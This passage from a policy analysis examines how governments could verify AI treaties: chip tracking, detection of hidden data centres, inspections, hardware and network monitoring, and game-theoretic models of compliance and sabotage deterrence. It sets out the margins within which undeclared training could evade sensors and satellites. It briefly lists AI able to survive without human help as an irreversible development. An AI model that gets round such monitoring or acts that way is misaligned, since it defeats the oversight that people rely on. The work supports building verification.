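Tracking also starts too late for chips that are already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to their owners. They expect that further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million untraced. Many of those probably belong to small companies that nobody has counted, so they are not necessarily hidden. Inspectors would also need to know where the chips are, and the large data centres that Epoch AI had located from public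 sources housed only 15% of the chips.

### Finding a hidden data centre

Satellite images reveal data centres mainly through their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100 uses about 10 megawatts (MW) and needs large cooling towers or water-cooled plants, which look odd next to such a small building. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

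A computer program that searches satellite images for data centres found every one above 10 MW in its test sample and missed all four below that size. The sample was small, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their estimate of the smallest detectable size rests on this one analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

Electricity records can help, because a data centre uses a lot of power day and night. But so do aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States, some using up to 500 MW. A foreign government would also need the local power company's cooperation to see the records, which would reveal much about the country's other industries.

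Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and training uses 40% of that speed on average, a country would need about 29,000 chips to reach the limit in 100 days.

chips needed = total operations ÷ (speed × share used × seconds)

= 10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000) ≈ 29,000

At about one kilowatt per chip, including cooling, the site would use 29 MW. The same calculation gives very different sites for other limits.

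| Training compute | Chips for 100 days | Power | Would satellite images reveal the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 290,000 | 290 MW | Yes, and it would be difficult to hide |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 | 29 MW | Probably, unless somebody hides it |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 | 2.9 MW | Doubtful |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 290 | 0.3 MW | Almost certainly not |

Four of the eight sources that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set a limit above which training would be illegal. One puts it at 10²⁴ FLOP, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. The strictest limit would cover more of the dangerous models, but a country could break it with three containers of chips.

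Better algorithms also shrink the site. Suppose the compute needed for a given dangerous ability falls by two-thirds every year. After one year, the site needs about 9,600 chips instead of 29,000, and its power draw drops below 10 MW. It needs about 3,200 chips after two years and about 1,100 after three. At this pace, an ability moves down one row of the table roughly every two years. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit and look for smaller buildings each time.

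A country could also train for 300 days instead of 100, which would cut the number of chips it needs to about 9,600, even without any progress in algorithms. Newer chips do more work per watt, which shrinks the site further.

A government might be able to hide even a large site. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can fully rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although the upper end would be difficult to conceal. A million untraced chips would be enough for more than 30 clusters of 29,000 each, if somebody managed to collect them.

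*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, also makes the pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to train large models across many scattered data centres with little loss of efficiency. Inspectors would then have to cover small data centres as well as large ones, and could not rely on satellite searches for large buildings.

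For now, searching for hidden sites is the weakest check against a government willing to conceal them. It works best with a high compute limit and good records of new chips, since a country that cannot get untracked chips has none to put in a hidden site.

### Inspection on site

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines whether inspectors of AI data centres could borrow the methods of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. IAEA inspectors visit plants during construction to check for hidden rooms or pipes, and they install cameras that reveal any tampering. Inspectors could do the same in data centres. They could also count the chips, compare them with the register and check the seals on monitoring equipment.

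An important limit of the nuclear comparison is that enriched uranium is evidence in itself, whereas an AI chip looks the same whether it is used to forecast the weather or to train a forbidden model. Inspectors can visit a site to see what equipment it has, but they need other methods to find out what it is used for.

Inspectors may also see things unrelated to the agreement. Under nuclear treaties, officials of the host country accompany inspectors everywhere to deal with this. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI data centres away from advanced military hardware, so that they can admit inspectors later without exposing weapons. Choosing a separate site costs little before construction, but moving an existing data centre would be very expensive.

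The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand an inspection of any site in another member country at short notice, and the host cannot refuse. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reports that no member has ever used this right. The threat of an inspection may deter some cheating, but routine visits are probably more dependable because nobody has to make an accusation to start one.

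### Security features inside chips

The most detailed record of what a chip does would come from the chip itself. A feature called secure boot lets a chip start only with approved basic software. That software could then keep a signed record of the programs, data and model the chip used. Confidential computing lets two parties run an agreed program on encrypted data. Both can read the program beforehand but see only its result.

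A country could use confidential computing to let foreign testers examine a model without giving them its weights. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced versions of it, and AISI has tried it in confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. Both sides wanted that pilot to succeed, but an agreement between rivals would need chips that can withstand attack by the government that owns them.

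Current chips are unlikely to meet that standard. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of such security features. The chip's designer or manufacturer may also be from the country being inspected. For example, an American inspector would have to trust a signed record from a Huawei chip, and a Chinese inspector would have to trust one from an Nvidia chip. Harack and colleagues add that nobody can check the full structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

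If inspectors found a flaw in the hardware, they usually could not fix it with an update. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. They think existing features might be good enough, but their evidence gives governments little reason to count on that.

Under some proposals, chips would also refuse work that breaks the rules. This would prevent violations as well as detect them, but it would require more trust than chips that only keep records, because it might give a foreign government a way to shut down a country's data centres. Requiring several parties to approve each shutdown would reduce that risk.

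### Devices outside the chips

Inspectors can avoid some of these problems by attaching separate devices to chips already in use. One such device, a network tap, copies a random sample of the data that chips send to each other. Inspectors then compare the sample with the declared work. Thousands of chips training one model must constantly exchange data, so a large undeclared training run should leave traces.

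The two main studies differ on how soon such devices could be ready. Harack and colleagues think governments could design, build and install some of them in as little as several months of focused work. Baker and colleagues expect more difficulty, because a tap that captures all traffic between chips would require changes to the most advanced networking hardware, and close coverage could take millions of devices. The quicker estimate is plausible for simple devices at a few points in the network. Harack and colleagues leave open how long a full system would take to install.

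A tap on a data centre's network exposes very sensitive data, because a company's model and training methods pass through the network. It is also useless if the data is encrypted and the company does not share the key. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), a proposal from April, describes a device that would sit on the data centre's cables. Simple optical splitters copy the signal, and the two countries generate any random numbers the device needs together so that neither can rig them. Neither country therefore has to trust a processor that the other built. The device is also meant to stop a company from sending out the results of undeclared work in disguised signals. The proposal estimates that developing a demonstration unit would cost roughly as much as employing a few engineers for a few months, but a working system in a large data centre would cost much more.

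Sensors that measure power use, temperature or electromagnetic signals reveal less about a company's secrets than taps do. Inspectors use the readings to estimate how much work the chips did. If the declared work should have taken 60 days but the chips ran at full power for 100, the company has to explain the other 40.

This method can miss more undeclared work in larger clusters. If the sensors could be wrong by 10%, the 29,000-chip cluster from the earlier example could do 10²⁵ FLOP of undeclared work in 100 days without raising suspicion. A cluster of 290,000 chips could do 10²⁶ FLOP undetected in the same time, enough for the entire forbidden training run. Sensors are therefore less useful in the largest data centres unless they become more precise or inspectors combine them with taps.

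Equipment fails and software sometimes runs slowly, so an unexplained reading would not prove that anyone had cheated. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for an explanation, then investigate the site more closely, and demand a temporary shutdown only if doubts remain.

### Confidential checks of the work itself

Taps and sensors can show that a declaration is probably complete. To find out whether it is true, inspectors can repeat some of the work. Harack and colleagues describe how they could do this without taking the company's secrets home:

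1. While a model trains, the company or a device on its network turns each piece of data into a short code called a cryptographic commitment. The code reveals nothing about the data, but the company cannot later substitute different data without the codes failing to match.
2. Inspectors choose some of the records at random after the company has committed to them.
3. The company sends the real data for those records to a neutral data centre that both countries have built and guard together.
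4. Computers there check that the data matches the codes, repeat that part of the work and compare the results.
5. Only a short answer leaves the building, such as "pass" or "fail".

Random selection keeps the cost down because a small sample catches most large frauds. If a share f of the records is false and inspectors check n of them, the chance of catching at least one is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of a company's records are false, checking 300 at random gives inspectors about a 95% chance of finding a false one, whether the company has a hundred thousand records or a hundred million. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a draft design, would use random sampling in this way. It would also repeat the work on several different machines, in case one is compromised, and wipe their memory afterwards.

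The formula assumes that inspectors recognise a false record when they see one. Two runs of the same AI program can give slightly different results, so inspectors must accept small differences, which a skilled cheat could try to exploit. Researchers have proposed further tests for such fakes, but have not solved the problem. The method also cannot detect work that the company did not record, so inspectors would still need the taps or sensors.

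The neutral data centre could also run safety tests. The inspected country would want to read the test program first to check that it is not designed to steal information, but the inspecting country would want to keep the test questions secret. Harack and colleagues suggest making the testing system open but keeping the questions secret. The strict limit on what leaves the building protects the inspected country even if it has not seen every question.

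Harack and colleagues conclude that governments cannot yet verify rules about what happens inside data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. They expect verification of AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even then, partly because armies would not accept the intrusion. Agreements to pool resources for a common project are already verifiable.

The five-year estimate depends on governments making the effort. Baker and colleagues identified only $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one promising family of devices, and another $2 million to $10 million expected for related work in 2025. Governments would also need to pay experts to attack the devices before relying on them, because a system that only its designers have tested could give both sides false confidence.

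### Staff and spies

Governments could start talking to the staff of AI companies much sooner than they could install new devices. A large secret project needs many people, and any of them might reveal it. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta listed 529 for Llama 3 and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. These lists probably leave out many others who would notice a violation, such as data centre maintenance staff.

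A good whistleblower programme would let employees see what their employer had declared, so that they could spot false statements. It could also give them regular private meetings with inspectors, so that they would not arouse suspicion by asking for one. The American financial regulator pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. For someone who exposes a secret government project, Scher adds the possibility of asylum for the whole family, which matters because a reward is worth little if the government can still punish the whistleblower's relatives.

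Interviews can reveal violations even when staff try to hide them, because people who lie may contradict each other. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention already have the right to interview staff. Interviews may also expose trade secrets, so the parties would need to agree beforehand what inspectors can ask about. Polygraphs would add little, because scientists have not shown them to be reliable. Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing better lie detectors, because governments could abuse them.

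A government can use its own intelligence agencies to check another country's compliance without that country's permission. Cold War arms treaties protected this practice by prohibiting each side from interfering with the other's means of monitoring, such as satellites. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than from its own work. But a government may be unable to publish its evidence without exposing its source, and other countries may not take its word. Spying also isn't limited to what an agreement covers, so an agency that breaks into a company to look for forbidden training may take the model as well.

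Harack and colleagues consider all these methods too unreliable to support an agreement by themselves, whereas Baker and colleagues treat them as full layers of verification whose effectiveness is uncertain. The disagreement matters most for an early agreement, when these would be almost the only methods available. They would probably be enough to check a low-stakes promise, such as reporting accidents, but a government giving up a military advantage would want more verification.

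They may also become less effective over time. If AI systems do more of the programming, a secret project will need fewer people, so fewer people might reveal it.

### Why limits on research are harder to check

Some proposals would restrict AI research as well as large training runs, because better algorithms can undo a compute limit. Scher, who works at MIRI and helped draft a treaty to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, examined 28 ways to support restrictions on research or check compliance with them.

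The main obstacle is that many experiments are small. Scher cites a study of the new methods behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out about half of these methods with the computing power of fewer than eight H100 chips, or roughly 10²¹ FLOP in total. That is a hundred-thousandth of the 10²⁶ FLOP training run. At the speed assumed earlier, eight chips would finish the work in less than four days and use about as much power as an electric shower. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

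Many ideas that work in a small model fail in a large one, and some of the most important advances show their full value only at large scale. A secret research group would therefore be tempted to test its methods on a large cluster that inspectors already monitor. Scher suggests that inspectors review the code for large training runs to look for methods that were unknown when the agreement began. Such reviews would make forbidden research less useful, but they would not help if the group had a large hidden cluster of its own.

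Inspectors could also concentrate on people. Scher thinks perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, far fewer than write software. These researchers' employers could register research plans in advance, let AI programs check their code for forbidden work, and admit permanent auditors, as American nuclear power plants have done since 1978. Many researchers would probably stop if the work became a crime. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, but calls this figure speculative.

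Even with full access, inspectors would have trouble recognising a violation. A forbidden experiment and a permitted one may use the same chips and software and nearly the same code. The difference may be what the researcher hopes to learn. A sudden improvement in a country's models could be a warning sign, but inspectors could not tell from it what caused the improvement, and a secret project would not release its models for testing.

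Automating AI research would make compliance harder to check. A secret project now needs both chips and rare experts, but if AI systems learn to do most of the research, it will need only chips and a capable model. Although monitoring an AI system at work raises fewer objections than monitoring a person, an AI system is much easier to copy and hide.

The methods that would help most in monitoring human researchers are also the most intrusive. Scher's list includes monitoring software on work computers, secured workplaces without personal devices, international search warrants and sting operations. A government could use these powers against critics or foreign competitors, and their use could discourage harmless research. A limit on large training runs is much less intrusive for the people involved and gives inspectors something physical to look for, so it is a better subject for a first agreement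 between governments that do not trust each other.

### Weights that are already public

All these methods rely on detecting something that a violator needs, such as a large cluster, a group of experts or a secret that somebody might reveal. A person who misuses a published model may need none of these. Inspectors could confirm that a developer had stopped publishing new weights, or that large websites had removed the old ones, but not that everyone who downloaded the weights had deleted them.

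Changing a published model also takes much less compute than training a new one. The treaty that Scher helped draft would limit further training of an existing model to 10²³ FLOP. By the earlier calculation, 29 chips could do that much training in 100 days. A user who only wanted to remove a model's safeguards could need far fewer chips.

Governments could require monitored chips to run only approved models. This might keep a dangerous open model out of the largest data centres, where somebody could run thousands of copies at once, but it would not affect unmonitored chips. The nearest precedent is the technical locks that film and music companies have long used to prevent copying, which have worked poorly.

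An agreement that covers open-weight models therefore has to require the test, and let the other side check it, before the developer publishes the weights.

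## When rival governments would keep an agreement

A government that signs an agreement on AI will later have chances to break it. Inspections deter cheating only if the government has enough to lose when it is caught. Economists and political scientists study such choices as games, in which each player's result depends on what both players do. These games use mostly invented numbers, but they help show which facts would determine whether an agreement lasts.

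### Two governments, two choices

Suppose two governments agree to pause work on more capable AI. Each can keep to the pause or secretly continue. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) assigns a value to each outcome. The table shows the values for one government, and the game is the same for the other.

| | The rival pauses | The rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| The government pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
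| The government advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

The values come from a few assumptions. Survival is worth 1 to each government. Full control of advanced AI is worth another 4, which the two governments share equally unless only one advances, in which case it gets all 4. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys all of this value is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing reduces a government's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2. A government that advances alone therefore gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

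These values make the game a prisoner's dilemma. If the rival pauses, a government gets 3.2 by advancing and 2.5 by pausing. If the rival advances, it gets 1.0 by advancing and 0.6 by pausing. Each government therefore advances whatever it expects the other to do, and both end up with 1.0 when they could have had 2.5 by pausing. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that applies game theory to AI safety, also treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas. In one scenario, a defence minister negotiates limits on autonomous attack drones. The minister's worst outcome is to obey the limits while the rival secretly builds swarms of drones.

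Fear of a shared disaster can change governments' incentives. If a catastrophe is more than 34% likely when only one country advances, cheating on a rival that pauses is worth less than 2.5. At 40%, cheating is worth 2.2, and a government that pauses while its rival advances gets 0.4. Each government then prefers to pause if the other does, but still prefers to advance if the other advances. Game theorists call this coordination problem a stag hunt, and *GT-HarmBench* uses it to describe the adoption of safe practices.

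In a stag hunt, governments need confidence in each other to keep an agreement, even without a penalty for cheating. With these numbers, a government does better by pausing only if it thinks its rival is at least two-thirds likely to pause too. Inspections could provide that confidence. Both governments also have to see the danger. If one puts the risk of advancing alone at 40% and the other at 20%, the less worried government still has a reason to cheat. Shared tests of dangerous capabilities could bring their estimates closer.

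Fear can also weaken an agreement. Suppose the risk when both governments advance is 60% instead of 40%, and everything else stays as in the table. A government that catches its rival cheating would then get 0.4 from racing and 0.6 from waiting, so it would be better off doing nothing, and the rival knows it. Game theorists call this game chicken. Although the danger of advancing alone supports an agreement, the danger of a race makes it harder to punish cheating by racing.

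### How likely detection has to be

In a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement lasts only if cheating doesn't pay. Let G be what a government gains, compared with keeping the agreement, if it cheats and nobody finds out in time. Let L be what it loses, on the same comparison, if inspectors catch it. If they catch it with probability p, its expected result is:

(1 − p) × G − p × L

Cheating stops paying when this falls below zero, which happens when:

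p > G ÷ (G + L)

If a government would gain 30 by cheating undetected and lose 20 if caught, inspectors need more than a 60% chance of catching it, since 30 ÷ 50 = 0.6. If the loss is 120, they need only more than a 20% chance, since 30 ÷ 150 = 0.2. A harsher penalty can therefore make up for weaker inspection.

A penalty deters only if governments expect somebody to impose it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually slow to act on violations and keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. If a government responds to only half of the violations it discovers, and the cheat keeps its gain in the other half, the chance of detection must exceed 40% for the larger penalty to deter cheating. For the smaller penalty it would have to exceed 120%, so even perfect inspection would not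 deter cheating.

Very harsh penalties have drawbacks too. Inspectors sometimes make mistakes, so a government that might suffer a heavy penalty even while obeying the rules has less reason to join. Rivals may also doubt a threat, such as a return to a dangerous race, that would hurt the government carrying it out.

### Why warning time can run out

Inspectors also have to detect cheating early enough for the other government to respond. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, argues that this warning time shrinks during a pause, even if both countries obey it.

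His model has two countries, a leader and a follower that is six months behind. The follower gets 81% of its initial progress from picking up the leader's methods. Both countries stop improving their AI models for a planned 36 months but continue safety research. Their computing power keeps doubling every six months because the agreement does not stop them from building data centres.

If the leader stops and the follower does not, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag. It progresses quickly while there is a lot to copy, then slows down as the gap closes and it has to rely on its own research. Proposition 1 expresses this for a follower whose own research runs at a constant speed:

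catch-up time ÷ original lag = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

Here u is the ratio of the follower's copying to its own research when the leader stops. When u is about 3.9, the follower takes twice its original lag to catch up.

A follower that starts cheating later catches up faster. After both countries have obeyed the pause for 24 months, the gap between their AI models is unchanged, but the follower has 16 times as much computing power. In the model, research speed grows with the square root of computing power, so the follower's own research is four times as fast. If it starts cheating then, it needs 5.74 months to catch up.

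A leader that slows down alone keeps its lead indefinitely only if it still advances at least as fast as the follower does through its own research (Proposition 2). Even then, its warning time may shrink. A leader that has agreed to a pause can threaten to restart development if it catches the follower cheating. This threat is credible only if restarting is worth more to the leader than waiting (Proposition 3), as it is in the table, where restarting is worth 1.0 and waiting 0.6.

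Proposition 4 adds the cost of monitoring. In the example, G is 3.2 − 2.5 = 0.7 and L is 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5, so inspectors need at least a 0.7 ÷ 2.2 chance of catching a cheat, or about 32%. Suppose the warning time is w months and inspectors would discover continued cheating at an average rate of m times a month. Their chance of discovering it in time is:

1 − e^(−mw)

This reaches 32% when m = 0.383 ÷ w, so a shorter warning time requires more monitoring. Each government pays 27 × m for monitoring and will not pay more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating, so m cannot exceed 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.0556. The required monitoring reaches this limit when the warning time falls to 6.89 months.

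| Months into the pause | Warning time in months | Monitoring needed (m) | Value of cooperating after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

Both governments could rationally join and comply with the agreement until month 18.9. By month 24, both would rather race than pay for enough monitoring, since each gets a payoff of 1.0 without an agreement. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation can last until month 31.8. After month 31.8, so little of the 36-month pause remains that a government that cheated could not catch up before the planned restart. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement cannot start at all, because the governments would pay for a monitoring level of at most 0.0278 but would need 0.0319 on the first day.

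### What the dates depend on

The warning time shrinks because computing power grows, but the dates depend on numbers Gan chose. He says his values for survival and control are not based on evidence, and he treats the monitoring cost as illustrative too. Changing one assumption at a time substantially shifts the last month in which an agreement is supportable.

| Assumption | Last supportable month |
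|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never supportable |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 55% of control in a race | 10.8 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never supportable |

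Shared safety research makes the agreement last longer because it makes the pause safer and therefore more valuable. The agreement is shorter if the follower has as much computing power as the leader, because the follower then needs only 4.4 months to catch up, even if it starts six months behind. An agreement with such a follower could begin if monitoring cost half as much.

Much also depends on what a cheat gains by catching up. Gan assumes that the leader loses its position once the follower passes the leader's paused models. But in his model, a leader that waits for the planned restart still reaches the final level of AI first, in month 39.6. If only finishing first mattered, the follower would gain nothing decisive by cheating.

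The game also uses milder risks than the scenario behind the rest of the model, in which a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. With that figure, the leader would at first rather wait than race, as in the game of chicken. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, and the leader's threat to race becomes credible after 6.1 months. Cooperation can be sustained only from that point until month 10.4.

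Governments might also want more protection than deterrence requires. With the minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating, a government that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, more than three times what either government would pay for at the start.

The model is more useful as a warning about long fixed-term agreements than as a forecast of 18.9 months. Gan wrote it partly to test the AI Futures Project's proposal for a pause from 2035 to 2040, which is much longer than any period in the table. He suggests requiring faster detection as the pause continues, or planning an earlier restart. Governments can also lengthen the warning time by slowing the follower. According to Proposition 5, a 10% cut in either the follower's own research or its copying adds about 0.6 months if the lead is six months and the catch-up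 time is 12 months.

Another option would be to limit new chips as well as training. The warning time would stop shrinking if computing power stopped growing. But both countries would give up more under this pause, because they would lose computing power they could have used to run existing models.

### Losing the option to restrain AI

Waiting to make an agreement also has risks. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether governments could still restrain AI if they decided to later. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assumes that they would ban training above a compute threshold, move large groups of chips into monitored data centres and restrict research that undermines the threshold. He lists developments that could make this harder and judges whether governments could reverse them.

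| How hard to reverse | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better algorithms; new methods that need less training compute; the creation or release of a catastrophically dangerous model; the release of AI that can survive without human help |
| Difficult | Untracked chips; chip production in many places; training across scattered small sites; failed limits on research; society's dependence on AI; a less favourable balance between countries |
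| Reversible | Ways to fool chip monitoring; the political influence of AI companies; refusal to accept inspections; weak enforcement |

The creation of a dangerous model matters because a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. After training, inspectors would have to monitor much smaller sites. The developer also could not prove that it had deleted the model, because training leaves many copies on different machines and the weights of even the largest open models take up only about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive.

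Better algorithms would also weaken the compute threshold. By different estimates, the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three to 60 each year. At the higher rate, a threshold could become useless within months.

Barnett acknowledges that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance. He therefore recommends early steps that cost relatively little, such as tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated, and making developers report what their models can do. His argument is strongest for chips whose location is already unknown and for published model weights. But he gives no probabilities or dates, so his argument supports keeping the option of restraint open more than it supports any particular deadline.

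His argument also creates a dilemma, because tools to verify work inside data centres may take another five years of serious effort. If governments wait for them, they may lose track of the chips and models they wanted to monitor. If they reach an agreement sooner, they would have to rely on simpler checks, and so would probably have to promise less.

### When inspection reveals too much

Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses up, but inspectors can also learn military secrets. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this risk is the main obstacle to limits on weapons. They say fear of secret cheating does not fully explain why such limits are rare, because a government could prove its honesty by giving its rival enough access.

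In the model, one country might arm and the other monitors it. Under a deal, monitoring has to be good enough to deter secret arming (the transparency requirement) without revealing so much that the monitoring country would rather exploit the information than keep the deal (the security requirement).

Suppose monitoring must have at least a 60% chance of catching a violation to deter cheating. If the inspected country becomes dangerously exposed only when monitoring catches 80% of violations, the two governments can choose any level between 60% and 80%. If it becomes exposed at 40%, no level works. In the model, if monitoring revealed only whether a country was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

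The arms agreements made between the two world wars fit this theory. Battleships took years to build in open shipyards, so spies could count them, and the great powers limited them without inspections. The same powers never agreed to limit aircraft or armies. Civilian factories could quickly switch to making military aircraft, so only intrusive inspections could have detected cheating. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have shown how small its stocks of war material were.

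AI chips, like aircraft but unlike battleships, can serve both civilian and military purposes. The trade-off between checking compliance and protecting secrets also depends on what else inspectors might find at a site. A commercial data centre probably contains fewer state secrets than a military one, although its model weights may be very valuable. An early agreement would therefore be easier to reach for commercial sites, but a government could then move forbidden work to military ones.

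### What nuclear and biological agreements show

The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a nuclear freeze in 1964 but later succeeded in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites, which let each side count the other's missile silos without sending inspectors.

Satellites alone could not verify the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, because the missiles it banned could move on mobile launchers. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not safely accept them itself, and it settled on narrower inspections with the Soviet Union. At a Soviet missile factory, American inspectors could use a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. A sealed data centre that reports only "pass"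 or "fail" would follow the same principle.

Changes in Soviet aims may also explain the INF Treaty. The successful round of talks began in 1985, the year Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, so those aims were changing along with Soviet views on inspection. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that meaningful arms control is impossible because the United States wants stability while its rivals want to overturn the existing order. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, sees Cold War agreements as part of a wider effort by both superpowers to prevent war and preserve their joint dominance.

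These accounts are partly compatible with Coe and Vaynman's theory, because a government has to want an agreement before it will look for a less revealing way to inspect. But Trachtenberg's conclusion is too strong, since the superpowers limited some weapons while they were still rivals.

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them after sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspections, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office responsible for his security. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was helping Saddam's opponents try to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

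The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran avoided some of this danger by requiring close monitoring of civilian nuclear plants but none of military bases. However, inspections cannot stop a government from openly leaving an agreement. The United States withdrew in 2018, even though international inspectors had reported that Iran was complying.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, is a harder test of the theory. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no routine inspections. The same laboratory can work on vaccines or weapons, so inspectors would need close access to many sites. The theory explains well why a draft inspection system failed in 2001. The United States rejected it, arguing that it would put national security and companies' confidential information at risk without reliably catching cheats.

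Coe and Vaynman's argument less easily explains why governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention when they could not check compliance. One reason is that the ban required little change from some of them. The United States had already given up its biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then ran a large secret weapons programme, which President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. Coe and Vaynman count an agreement as a deal only if the parties stop arming, so the Soviet case supports their argument.

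The convention may still discourage governments that have little interest in biological weapons, but it is a poor model for an agreement between rivals that both want the forbidden technology. A ban on small AI experiments would have the same weakness, whereas a limit on large data centres is more like the INF Treaty.

Coe and Vaynman identify three things that can ease the trade-off: a trusted third party that reports only on compliance, better ways to monitor from outside, and more open societies. The Iraqi case shows how quickly a third party can lose that trust if one side uses it to spy.

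### Whether threats of sabotage could replace an agreement

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a way for rivals to restrain each other without a long treaty. They expect a government to sabotage a rival's project before it can produce superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If both governments know this, neither has much reason to try to build it. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A government would start with covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centres.

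They argue that a moratorium would fail without the threat of force, because armies want some of the capabilities it would ban. Sabotage also avoids the problem in the game of chicken, because a government that catches a cheat could disable the cheat's project instead of joining a dangerous race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is otherwise critical of MAIM, agrees that mutual deterrence would slow both sides down.

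Governments have been willing to sabotage dangerous projects before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites Allied attacks on Nazi Germany's nuclear programme, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. These cases don't show that sabotage reliably stops a determined rival, since North Korea still built nuclear weapons.

MAIM relies on sabotage, which also requires a government to know what its rival is doing. Jason Ross Arnold's essay *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that progress towards superintelligence is harder to observe than supporters of MAIM admit. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* adds that the limits that would trigger sabotage are unclear, and that sabotage might not be able to stop a project. Without agreed inspections, a government would have to rely largely on its spies, who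 might miss a dangerous project or provoke an attack by mistaking a harmless one for a threat.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also doubtful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calculates how valuable a prize must be before a nuclear first strike pays:

minimum prize = (I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π

Here I is the cost of acting, D is the damage from nuclear war and π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before it can retaliate. If I is 1, D is 100 and π is 10%, the prize must be worth at least 910. If the damage doubles to 200, the minimum rises to 1,810, so more destructive retaliation makes a first strike less attractive.

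The paper finds no equivalent in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), because it assumes that the winner would dominate completely and the loser could not strike back. If the winner loses control of its AI, the country that waited suffers too. This conclusion would be weaker if the winner's advantage were smaller, but it shows why MAIM depends so much on timing. Its threat has to work before the rival succeeds, whereas a nuclear power can retaliate after an attack.

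Hendrycks and Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that capable governments would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that the right measures could turn this impulse into stable deterrence. Their reply makes sense if the alternative is unplanned attacks. But MAIM would still need much of what an agreement provides, because Hendrycks and colleagues see a role for inspections, and governments would have to agree on which projects justify sabotage.

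It could also become less stable over time. *Against racing to AGI* warns that better protection might make covert sabotage and cyberattacks ineffective. A government that wanted to stop its rival would then have only military strikes left.

Threats of sabotage could also give a government good reason to keep inspectors away from its data centres, as Iraq kept them away from its palaces. The threats would do less damage to an agreement if both sides reserved them for violations they had defined in advance, and if inspectors recorded as little as possible that would help someone attack a site.

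## What governments have agreed so far

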